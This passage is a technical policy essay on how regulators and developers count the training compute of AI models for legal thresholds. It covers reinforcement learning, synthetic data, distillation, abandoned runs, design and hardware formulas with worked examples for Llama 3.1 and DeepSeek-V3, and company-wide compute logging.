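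The article describes two problems that need different remedies. One is compute that the rules don't cover, which better drafting can fix. The other is that some operations improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though it is guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o. It argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

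For now, a simple sum is better than a total that counts each FLOP of reinforcement learning as several, provided the developer reports each item separately. Nobody knows how much more reinforcement learning should count. Epoch AI says that how each kind of compute contributes to capability is poorly understood, and the value of reinforcement learning also depends on how good the pre-trained model is. If someone finds a defensible weighting, a regulator could use the separate figures to recalculate old totals.

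Listing items separately would also expose disagreements that a single total hides. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 20% as much compute as its pre-training, while the study of reinforcement learning cited earlier estimates 3.75%. Outside estimates can differ fivefold even for a well-documented model, so a regulator can't rely on them to fill in what a developer leaves out.

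### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating the attempts is inference, because the model's parameters don't change during that step. A rule that counts only operations that update parameters could therefore miss much of the computation used in training.

Suppose that 2.0 × 10^25 of the invented model's 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning went into attempts and 0.5 × 10^25 into updates. Without the attempts, pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data total 0.85 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

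The reason to count attempts in reinforcement learning is that the model learns from them, and a developer has to run the bad ones to find the good ones. The objections are mostly practical. Attempts may run on different chips from the updates, at a different utilisation, and the developer throws many of them away. SB 53's reference to computing for reinforcement learning and the Commission's general rule are both probably wide enough to include attempts.

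Reward models are harder. These are separate models that score the attempts, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited them, along with a "universal verifier", for the company's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train them. It doesn't list the compute used to run them as an exclusion, so that part presumably counts. The exclusion avoids charging one reward model to several products, but it also leaves out a growing investment that directly affects what the main model learns. A drafter who wants to include it could write:

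> The developer shall count all operations used in reinforcement learning, including those used to generate attempts, score them, update the model, and train any reward model made for this purpose. Operations used on attempts that the developer discards also count.

### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data can use a substantial share of the compute budget. For phi-4, which was trained on an unusually large amount of synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute. Excluding this compute from the count would favour developers who generate text with models over those who gather human writing, even if the resulting models were equally capable.

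The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt, since a developer who gathers text from the internet may be unable to tell which text was written by a machine.

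The Commission doesn't say who must have published the data for this exemption to apply, or when, so a developer's own dataset appears to become exempt once the developer releases it. To address the same problem for open resources in general, Casper and colleagues suggest that developers still count anything they released themselves within about six months before the project began.

The compute used to generate purchased data is hard to count because the buyer may not know which model wrote the data or how many drafts the seller rejected. In its consultation draft, the European Commission (2025) proposed accepting reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method.

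The word "data" may also be too narrow. Other models produced whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Developers also use models to sort and filter text that people wrote.

> The developer shall count operations that a model performs to write, select or filter training material, or to build training environments, whether the developer runs the model or pays someone else to. Material that was freely available before the project began is exempt, unless the developer or an affiliate released it in the preceding six months.

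### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". This takes compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce material for the student, and to train the student. According to Epoch AI, most policies count only the compute used to train the student. Its early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. More recently, Meta used its large Behemoth model to train smaller Llama 4 models.

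Casper and colleagues consider the omission of compute used to train teacher models the most important gap in narrow counting rules. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that helped to teach it. They credit the Commission with counting teachers' training compute, but they were reading the consultation draft, and the final annex excludes it.

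There are good reasons to exclude the teacher's compute. Suppose the invented model teaches five students, each with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training of its own. If each one inherits the teacher's 1.85 × 10^26 FLOP, all five cross the 10^26 threshold, even though some may be small models for a single task, such as sorting email. A regulator who adds up the totals also counts the teacher's training run five times. But excluding the teacher's compute makes a student that keeps nearly all of the teacher's abilities look like a minor model.

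Adding the teacher model's compute to the student model's total handles both cases badly. A presumption works better because the developer can rebut it with test results. The AI Act already lets developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP argue that their model lacks the most advanced capabilities.

The presumption has to include a company's own teacher models. Microsoft AI (2026) describes its MAI-Thinking-1 model as trained "without distillation from third-party models". Bouchard points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that the company's report still describes self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself. The compute total already includes the teacher's training if the teacher is an earlier stage of the same model, but it omits the extra training if the teacher is a separately trained copy.

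> A model trained to imitate a covered model (the teacher) is also covered if its own training exceeds 10^24 FLOP and its developer, an affiliate or a contractor trained the teacher. The developer may rebut this by showing that the model's capabilities are well below the teacher's.

The 10^24 figure is only an example of a threshold meant to exclude small student models. The clause also excludes companies that train models on the outputs of a competitor's public service without its agreement, since they can't report how much compute the competitor used.

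### Experiments and abandoned runs

Discarded branches are the largest disputed item for the invented model. The Frontier Model Forum leaves them out because the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. Casper and colleagues object that this exclusion lets developers hide substantial parts of a project.

Their objection is strong if the aim is to measure what a company invests in AI, but weaker if the aim is to set a threshold for a single model. Two developers can produce identical models, one at the first attempt and the other after four failures, and the failures don't make the second model more dangerous. Experiments are also hard to assign to a single model, because one finding about training methods may help every model the company makes for years. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area.

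The European Commission's test is more precise than the Forum's. It leaves out compute that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or a failed experiment in making synthetic data. The Commission's consultation draft had excluded activities before the main pre-training run, such as small test runs. The final test is better because an early run can still supply weights or data to the finished model.

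The word "humans" will cause trouble, though. If an AI agent reads the results of a thousand experiments and designs the next training run, no person may have learned the lesson. Read literally, the exclusion then stops applying, and a company that automates its research has to count experiments that a company with human researchers can leave out. Some drafters may like that result, but the Commission gives no sign that it intended it. A test based on what physically passes into the model avoids the problem:

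> The developer may leave out a run if the released model contains no weights from it and was not trained on data generated in it. The developer shall report the compute of all omitted runs as a separate total.

The separate total keeps the 8.0 × 10^25 visible, and an account of the company's whole compute use can pick it up.

The same test applies to crashes. If a run fails on day 50 and restarts from a copy saved on day 48, the first 48 days count because their results are in the final weights, but the two lost days don't.

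### Recomputed and repeated operations

Training runs forward through the model to produce a prediction, then backward to work out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, developers often delete these results and recalculate them when needed, which is called gradient checkpointing.

Recalculating results to save memory adds nothing to what the model can do, so the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude it. If it were counted, a developer with less memory per chip would report a higher figure for the same model. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware performs, even multiplications by zero, because each exclusion gives developers another way to lower the total they report.

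A forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic in a full training step, so recomputing the whole pass adds about a third to the total. For the invented model's pre-training, this adds 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 has no rule on recomputation, and counting it would raise the model's total under that law from 0.95 × 10^26 to 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold.

The Forum and the Commission are right to exclude repeated operations from the total they compare with the threshold, but anyone who measures compute from outside will count those operations too. An auditor needs to know how many operations were repeated to reconcile the two totals.

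Repeated training on the same data counts each time, because every pass changes the parameters. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens of training.

> The developer shall leave out operations that only repeat a calculation to save memory, and shall report their number separately. Every pass over the training data counts, including repeated passes.

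### Merged, reused and enlarged models

Developers can average the weights of several models, start a new model from an old one's weights, or enlarge a trained model and continue training it. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the resulting model. The Frontier Model Forum counts the compute used to train each part of a combined model if the developer then trained the parts together. A chat model and a separate safety filter that were never trained together count as two models, even if customers always use them as a pair.

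The Forum's test is sensible for systems made of separate parts, but it leaves unclear how to treat simple weight averaging, because a developer can merge weights without further training. The Commission's rule settles that case.

Standards also differ on whether to count the compute used to train an open model that a developer builds on. Suppose a company starts from an open model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Under the second of the seven principles, it is only 2 × 10^25, because the developer got the starting model for free. Casper and colleagues argue that open models often have poor records and already give everyone a minimum level of capability. But the new model may be well above that minimum, and its abilities don't depend on who paid for the first stage. The full total should decide whether the law covers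 the model, but who must then comply is a separate question.

> A model's training compute includes the compute used to train every earlier model whose weights it contains or started from, whoever trained them.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The figure is indicative, and the Commission still judges individual cases. Most such companies have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning.

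The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would have been easy to reach with a large model and nearly impossible with a small one.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For the invented model, a third of the true total is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify the model therefore becomes a provider if the original developer keeps its compute figure secret, but not if the developer publishes it.

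The final guidelines also dropped a useful test from the consultation draft, which was whether the original and added compute together exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is 22% of the original. Under the draft, the European Commission would have treated the modifier as the provider of a model with systemic risk, provided it knew or should have known the original figure. Under the final one-third rule, the modifier probably isn't a provider. The same problem arises when several companies modify a model in turn and each adds 20%.

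California has a similar gap. The California Legislature adds the original run to later modifications when it measures a model, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". A start-up that fine-tunes an open model of more than 10^26 FLOP would then produce a frontier model without being a frontier developer, and nobody might owe a transparency report for the modified version. A court could also read the definition the other way, which would bring in every hobbyist who adjusts a large open model. A clause with two tests avoids both results:

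A company that modifies another company's model is responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or if it takes the model's total compute past the threshold for the first time. The total includes all earlier modifications.

### Safety testing and safety training

If safety work counts towards the threshold, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to do less safety work. The European Commission removes part of this incentive by excluding evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, because neither changes the model. It still counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests, since this changes the model's parameters.

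Casper and colleagues would go further and exempt that training, along with work such as filtering child abuse material out of the data. To qualify, an activity must not make the model more capable as a side effect, and the developer must justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check. They admit this is hard to apply, because companies can present ordinary product work as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful.

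The incentive is probably weaker than it sounds. By the 2024 estimate cited earlier, fine-tuning took around 1% of pre-training compute. At that rate a round of safety training for the invented model would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 0.95 × 10^26 the model is 5 × 10^24 below the threshold, enough for seven such rounds. Counting them would tempt only a developer who was already very close to the line, and an exemption with no upper limit would be worth far more to a dishonest developer than to an honest one. A small, capped exemption removes most of the temptation at little risk:

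> Testing that does not change the model does not count. The developer may also leave out training whose only purpose is to reduce risks to the public, up to 2% of the total, if it records why the training does not make the model more capable.

### Inference after release

A training compute threshold doesn't account for capabilities a model gains during use. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude much better at programming by giving it outside tools, without more training.

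Counting inference would be a poor remedy, because the total depends mainly on how many customers a model has. A weak but popular model would eventually cross any threshold, while a dangerous one with few users would stay below it. The developer also couldn't know the total at release. A regulator can address the extra capability more directly by testing the model with the tools and reasoning time that users will have.

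Two kinds of computation after release count toward the total. The first is the computation used to generate answers for customers, if the developer saves those answers and trains on them, because they are then synthetic data like any other. The second is further training. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and expects the developer to keep monitoring the total. A model released at 0.95 × 10^26 operations could therefore cross a 10^26 threshold later through updates.

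Developers often sell several versions based on one pre-trained model, and assessing each one separately would be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they report only the best version in each fixed period, such as six months. But developers may decide for themselves which version is best, and the version that scores highest on general tests may not be the most useful for an attack. A regulator can limit full reports to the best version and still ask for a list of all the versions.

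> Operations used to serve users do not count, unless the developer later trains a model on the output. Training after release counts towards the same model's total. The developer shall list every version above the threshold and report in full on the most capable one and any other the regulator selects.

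## Calculating the compute of a training run

A developer can calculate the number of operations covered by a standard either from the model's size and the amount of data it trained on, or from the number of chips used, how long they ran and how fast. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives a formula for each approach and lets developers use any other method that is accurate enough.

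### From the model's design

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the model multiplies its parameters by numbers that represent the text. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs 4, because it needs two more multiplications of the same size. One works out how to change the parameters in each layer, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

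training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 48 billion FLOP per token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula for most training stages in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Developers usually plan the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they can also use the formula to forecast compute.

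The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. The cost of attention grows with the length of the text. If a model has L layers, represents each token with d numbers (its width) and trains on texts of s tokens, attention adds about 6 × L × s × d FLOP per token. As a share of the basic formula, that is

extra share ≈ (L × s × d) ÷ parameters

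Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Attention adds 4% to the compute on texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% on texts of 131,072 tokens. Meta used the long texts for about 5% of the training data, so attention adds about 7% overall. This matches the more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, who get 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP with attention and 3.8 × 10^25 without. Both results are probably slightly high, because Meta lengthened the texts in six steps and blocked attention between unrelated documents.

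A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters, where L is the number of layers and d is the width. The extra share then simplifies to s ÷ 12d, where s is the text length, so it is small when the width is much larger than a twelfth of the text length. A footnote in the European Commission's annex gives a similar test, but compares a twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters, not the width. Since parameters run into the billions, practically every language model passes. This looks like a drafting error, and anyone who copies the annex should correct it.

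Mixture-of-experts models can cause a much larger error. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Putting the larger number into the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 18 times the correct figure and well above the European threshold of 10^25. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters. The annex limits this version to dense models, the only ones for which the total is correct, because they use every parameter for every token.

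Some stages need a number other than 6:

- Recomputing the whole forward pass raises it to 8, though the extra 2 don't count under the Commission's rule.
- A frozen parameter, one that the developer keeps fixed while training others, costs about 4, because nobody needs to know how to change it. If a developer freezes 90 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters, the total falls by 30%.
- Generating text costs 2 per parameter per token, because there is no backward pass.

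The compute used to generate text matters most in reinforcement learning. The hypothetical model from the previous section used 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP in this stage to generate attempts and 0.5 × 10^25 to learn from them. If it has 500 billion active parameters, it generated 20 trillion tokens and trained on only 1.7 trillion. A developer who applied the standard formula to the training tokens alone would miss four-fifths of the stage's compute. Erben and colleagues calculate an even wider gap for AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it.

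### From the hardware

The European Commission's hardware formula is the multiplication from the introduction:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, the Commission uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

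Most of the uncertainty is in utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20–60% for language models. Engineers also use "utilisation" for several different measurements. The formula requires the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. If the developer also counts repeated operations, a run at 40% with full recomputation appears to be at 53%. Monitoring software often displays the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which can be close to 100% while the arithmetic runs at 40% of peak speed. In its annex, the Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without saying which measurement it means. An engineer who entered the share of time the chip was busy could report more than double the true compute.

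The two formulas are also less independent than they appear, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the design formula. They multiply the tokens the cluster processes each second by the FLOP per token from the model's design, then divide by the cluster's peak speed. Multiplying that utilisation by chips, time and peak speed therefore mostly gives the design formula again. An auditor gets a better check by ignoring the developer's utilisation figure, dividing the design total by what the chips could have done at peak speed, and judging whether the implied utilisation is plausible. If a developer reports only a third of its tokens, a run at 45% utilisation appears to be at 15%, which should prompt questions, but a run at 60% appears to be at 20% and might pass.

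A hardware total includes the compute used by every technique the developer ran, even one that nobody thought to list. But it doesn't show how much compute each activity used, and it omits work done on other companies' chips, such as generating synthetic data with a commercial model. Erben and colleagues still prefer hardware measurement for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design.

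Their preference is hard to reconcile with the counting rules in the previous section. A developer who must exclude the training of reward models and report abandoned runs separately needs a compute figure for each activity, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that only the design method provides this. The design method should therefore determine whether a model crosses a threshold, with the hardware method as a check.

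### Counting with a profiler

A profiler is software that counts a model's operations while the model runs. It records the size of each matrix multiplication in one training step. Multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × k matrix takes about 2 × m × n × k FLOP, so the profiler can add up the FLOP for the whole step. The developer then multiplies that total by the number of steps. This method suits unusual designs because the count covers attention, frozen layers and active experts without a separate formula for each.

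A single training step may not represent the whole run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a run that began with 4 million tokens per step, soon moved to 8 million and used 16 million for most of the data. A developer who profiled one of the first steps and multiplied by the total number of steps would count only about 30% of the run's compute. Profilers can also miss operations in custom code, and Erben and colleagues caution that chip drivers and compilers affect the number of operations the hardware performs. A standard should require developers to profile at least one step for every combination of batch size, text length and training method.

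### Two models calculated both ways

Meta and DeepSeek published enough about their 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, to try both formulas. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's training times, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The table uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for both chips in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

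| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Design total (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Maximum in those hours, 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation, 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |
| Implied utilisation, 8-bit peak | Not applicable | 17% |

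For Llama, 35% is lower than the 38–43% utilization that Meta measured. At the speed Meta reports for its main setup, 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the published chip-hours give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than the design total. Downtime probably explains much of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults, with useful training taking up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At exactly 90%, the hardware total falls to 4.0 × 10^25, close to the design total of 4.06 × 10^25 when attention is included. The agreement is partly coincidental, since 90% is a minimum and the published hours may include later training stages.

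DeepSeek's figures are consistent too, but they are weaker evidence. The company says each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. It may therefore have multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up its logs, in which case the total could leave out downtime. It also trained extra modules that predict several tokens ahead, and the 37 billion active parameters probably don't include them.

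DeepSeek lists another 119,000 hours for training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Together these add about 5% to the pre-training hours. At the same speed, all three stages come to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The hours exclude earlier research and experiments.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek's small number of GPU-hours with Llama's larger number, and notes that some people doubt the DeepSeek figures. The calculation removes part of that doubt, because both companies got about 340 trillion useful FLOP/s from each chip, so DeepSeek didn't need implausibly fast hardware. It used fewer hours mainly because its model has about one-eleventh as many active parameters as Llama's. But the calculation can't show whether DeepSeek left other runs out of its figures.

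Newer open models often come with parameter and token counts but no GPU-hours. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, but gives no GPU-hours to compare with this estimate. At 35% utilisation, the run should have taken about 1.4 million H100-hours, and a regulator could ask the developer whether it did.

### How accurate the figure has to be

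The European Commission expects an estimate to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. The 30% margin covers the gap between the two Llama totals. With this margin, a developer that reports more than 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP may have used more than 10^25.

One of the Commission's worked examples seems to fall far outside this margin. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters, from 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50%. It doesn't name the model, but the size and hours match what Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B. For that model, *UberWeb* uses the design formula with 9 trillion tokens and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twelfth of the Commission's estimate.

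If both sets of inputs are right, the implied utilisation is about 4%. Small models often run inefficiently on large chips. Meta also trained this one to imitate larger Llama models, and the hours may include running those larger models. The Commission's estimate is above the 10^23 FLOP threshold that indicates a general-purpose model, while the design estimate is below it. The Commission used Model H and seven other models to support that threshold. Estimates for the other seven range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold still looks reasonable without Model H.

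Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the smaller number. This is harmless for Llama 3.1 405B. For Model H, it gives about 1.0 × 10^23, almost exactly the threshold, and hides that one of the inputs must be badly wrong or cover different work. A large disagreement between the two results should lead to an investigation.

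Researchers who know a model's parameter and token counts can still publish different compute totals. For Llama 3 8B, the basic formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10^23. Adding attention between every pair of tokens closes most of the gap, including the half of the pairs in which a token would attend to later text. The model doesn't use that half, and efficient software doesn't compute it. A standard should require developers to leave it out of their totals.

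The same table lists 8.58 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-14B, nearly six times the basic formula's result. This is also higher than the table's figure for the newer Qwen3-14B, which has the same number of parameters and was trained on twice as many tokens. Attention is unlikely to explain the whole gap with the formula. Because no method is stated, readers can't tell whether the figure reflects an unusual assumption or a mistake.

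### Number formats

Storing numbers with fewer bits makes them less precise but speeds up a chip's arithmetic. Halving the bits typically doubles the chip's peak speed. This complicates both measuring compute and setting policy.

Choosing the right peak speed is difficult. DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic but kept attention and some other sensitive parts at higher precision, so neither format's peak is quite right. An inspector who knew only the GPU-hours, used the 8-bit peak and assumed 35% utilisation would estimate 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the design total. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which risks an overestimate. Chip makers may also advertise a peak that holds only when half the parameters are zero, and most training runs can't use it.

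Regulators have to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one. The European Commission counts all formats equally. The best argument for this is that a model seems to learn almost as much per operation in 8-bit training as in 16-bit training. DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both formats, on about a trillion tokens each, and found that the 8-bit versions' error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions'. If an 8-bit operation counted as half, a developer could use twice as many 8-bit operations below the same threshold and get a more capable model.

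Some AI safety writers have informally proposed gentler weights, based on how much each format contributes to training. An 8-bit multiplication would count as 1 "standard FLOP", a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 4-bit one as 0.7. This would raise Llama's total by a fifth and leave DeepSeek's nearly unchanged. Weighting formats this way is sound in principle, but the proposed weights are placeholders, and a correction of this size is smaller than the Commission's margin of error. Counting all formats equally is simpler and good enough for now, provided developers record the format.

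Extremely small number formats may eventually require a change to the formula. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues calculate from its energy use that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. But energy is a poor basis for counting compute, because a developer could then lower its legal total by saving electricity without making the model less capable.

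A statute's wording also affects which operations count. Heim and Koessler prefer the term "operations" because training might move from floating-point numbers to integers. SB 53 covers both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations.

### Estimating undisclosed models

Outsiders use the same two formulas and fill in missing inputs from public statements, leaks and typical values. Epoch AI maintains the best-known collection of these estimates. Erben and colleagues applied both formulas to 23 models in Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough information, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work by Epoch researchers, who found a difference of at most a factor of two even when they had to guess some inputs.

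Those results probably understate the error for closed models, because developers who disclose enough to test the methods also leave less to guess. GPT-4 shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. According to a report that Erben and colleagues cite, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s. They also say that large runs usually last two to four months. An outsider with only this information would calculate:

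- Low: 25,000 chips × 60 days × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 20% ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP
- High: 25,000 chips × 120 days × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 60% ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is inside that range but well below its middle. An outsider could therefore reasonably suspect that GPT-4 exceeds the threshold, though a regulator would want the developer's records before imposing a duty.

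A new flagship model may also take less compute to train than the one before it. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model instead of doing another very large pre-training run. OpenAI hasn't published either model's total, so the comparison is an inference. If it is right, a regulator who used release dates or test scores to rank the two models by compute would get the order wrong.

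Outsiders have even less information about the training compute of the closed models of 2026. McCandlish's statement gives only an upper limit for most of that year's Claude models, and OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published totals for theirs.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) presents a way to estimate a closed model's parameter count from how much factual knowledge it holds, and includes Claude Opus 4.7 among its models. At best, this provides one input to the compute formula. The formula needs only the active parameters, but factual knowledge may reflect all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. The number of training tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning are also unknown, so Opus 4.7 appears to have no checkable public compute estimate.

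### A procedure for developers

A standard could require the following steps, whichever counting rule it adopts.

1. List every stage that counts. For each one, record the active parameters, the tokens trained on, the tokens generated and the typical text length.
2. Calculate each stage from the design, using 6 FLOP per parameter for training, 2 for generating text and about 4 for frozen parameters. Add attention when the texts are longer than the model's width, the point at which it adds about 8%. Use a profiler for designs that don't fit the formula.
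3. Calculate the same stages from the hardware. Use the peak speed for the number format actually in use, and treat each chip type and period separately. Subtract downtime, and list recomputation as its own item.
4. Compare the two totals. If they differ by more than 30%, or if the implied utilisation is outside 20–60%, find the cause before reporting anything. An honest explanation may exist, as with DeepSeek's 17% of the 8-bit peak.
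5. Report the design total, the hardware total and a range. If the top of the range is above the threshold, treat the model as covered unless better measurements bring it down.
6. Make the first calculation before training, then replace the forecast with actual tokens and hours when training ends. Update it after any later training.
7. Keep the model's specifications, token counts, cluster details for each stage, utilisation measurements and all assumptions. Summaries of the chip logs should usually be enough. As Erben and colleagues point out, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour, so handing over a separate log for each chip would overwhelm both the developer and the regulator. The developer should still keep the original logs long enough for an auditor to test the summaries against a sample.

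## Accounting for all of a company's compute and auditing the account

A developer can correctly report the training compute of every released model and still leave out much of the computing its chips did. For example, a per-model rule may not cover the hypothetical model's 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP of experiments and abandoned runs. A compute account includes them because it is a ledger that assigns all of a company's GPU-hours to uses such as training, research and serving customers.

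Interest in these accounts grew in 2026 as AI companies automated more of their own research, because a per-model threshold can miss that research entirely. Lifland argues that a rule that only delays large training runs would let unused improvements in methods pile up, a problem he calls a "software overhang". The next run the regulator allowed could then produce a sudden jump in capability, and someone could steal the improved methods in the meantime.

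*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests comparing the inference a company runs for its own staff and agents with the inference it sells. If both grow at a similar rate, the company is probably just getting bigger, but if internal inference grows much faster, AI is probably doing more of the research.

Proposals differ on how the account should be used. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would act only after automated research passed the risk threshold described earlier. Dean and Larsen want to start in January 2027. They roughly estimate that limiting research on capabilities to 15% of a company's compute would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They doubt a year is enough, and want governments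 to use it to agree on something more durable.

### Logging every workload

Dean and Larsen's method starts with a database of all the workloads, or jobs, that run on the company's chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, chip type, time window and person or account responsible, along with other fields that depend on the workload.

| Type of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any jobs or agents that the job started |
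| Inference for customers | Model, tokens, transcript if the company keeps one, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The same details, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, tokens, transcript if the company keeps one, and the workload under watch |

In one made-up entry, an employee's training script runs on a set of web text for 96,000 GPU-hours. An auditor who sees it can ask for the script and the dataset. The links between jobs matter because one agent may start hundreds of experiments, and without the links each would look like a small, unrelated job.

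Some customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of what the model read or wrote, so the log can show only how much they used the model. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, so a standard probably has to accept this gap and rely on bills and token counts.

Researchers disagree about how close companies are to having such a database. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the feasibility of reporting compute by use as moderate to high, because companies probably already track compute meticulously to control costs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) says that laboratories don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need. Both can be right, because a finance department has to know which team used a cluster and what it cost, but has no reason to record whether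 the team's experiment made models safer or more capable.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

The next step is to convert the logged GPU-hours into H100-equivalents. The simplest conversion uses peak speed:

H100-equivalent hours = GPU-hours × (the chip's peak speed ÷ an H100's peak speed)

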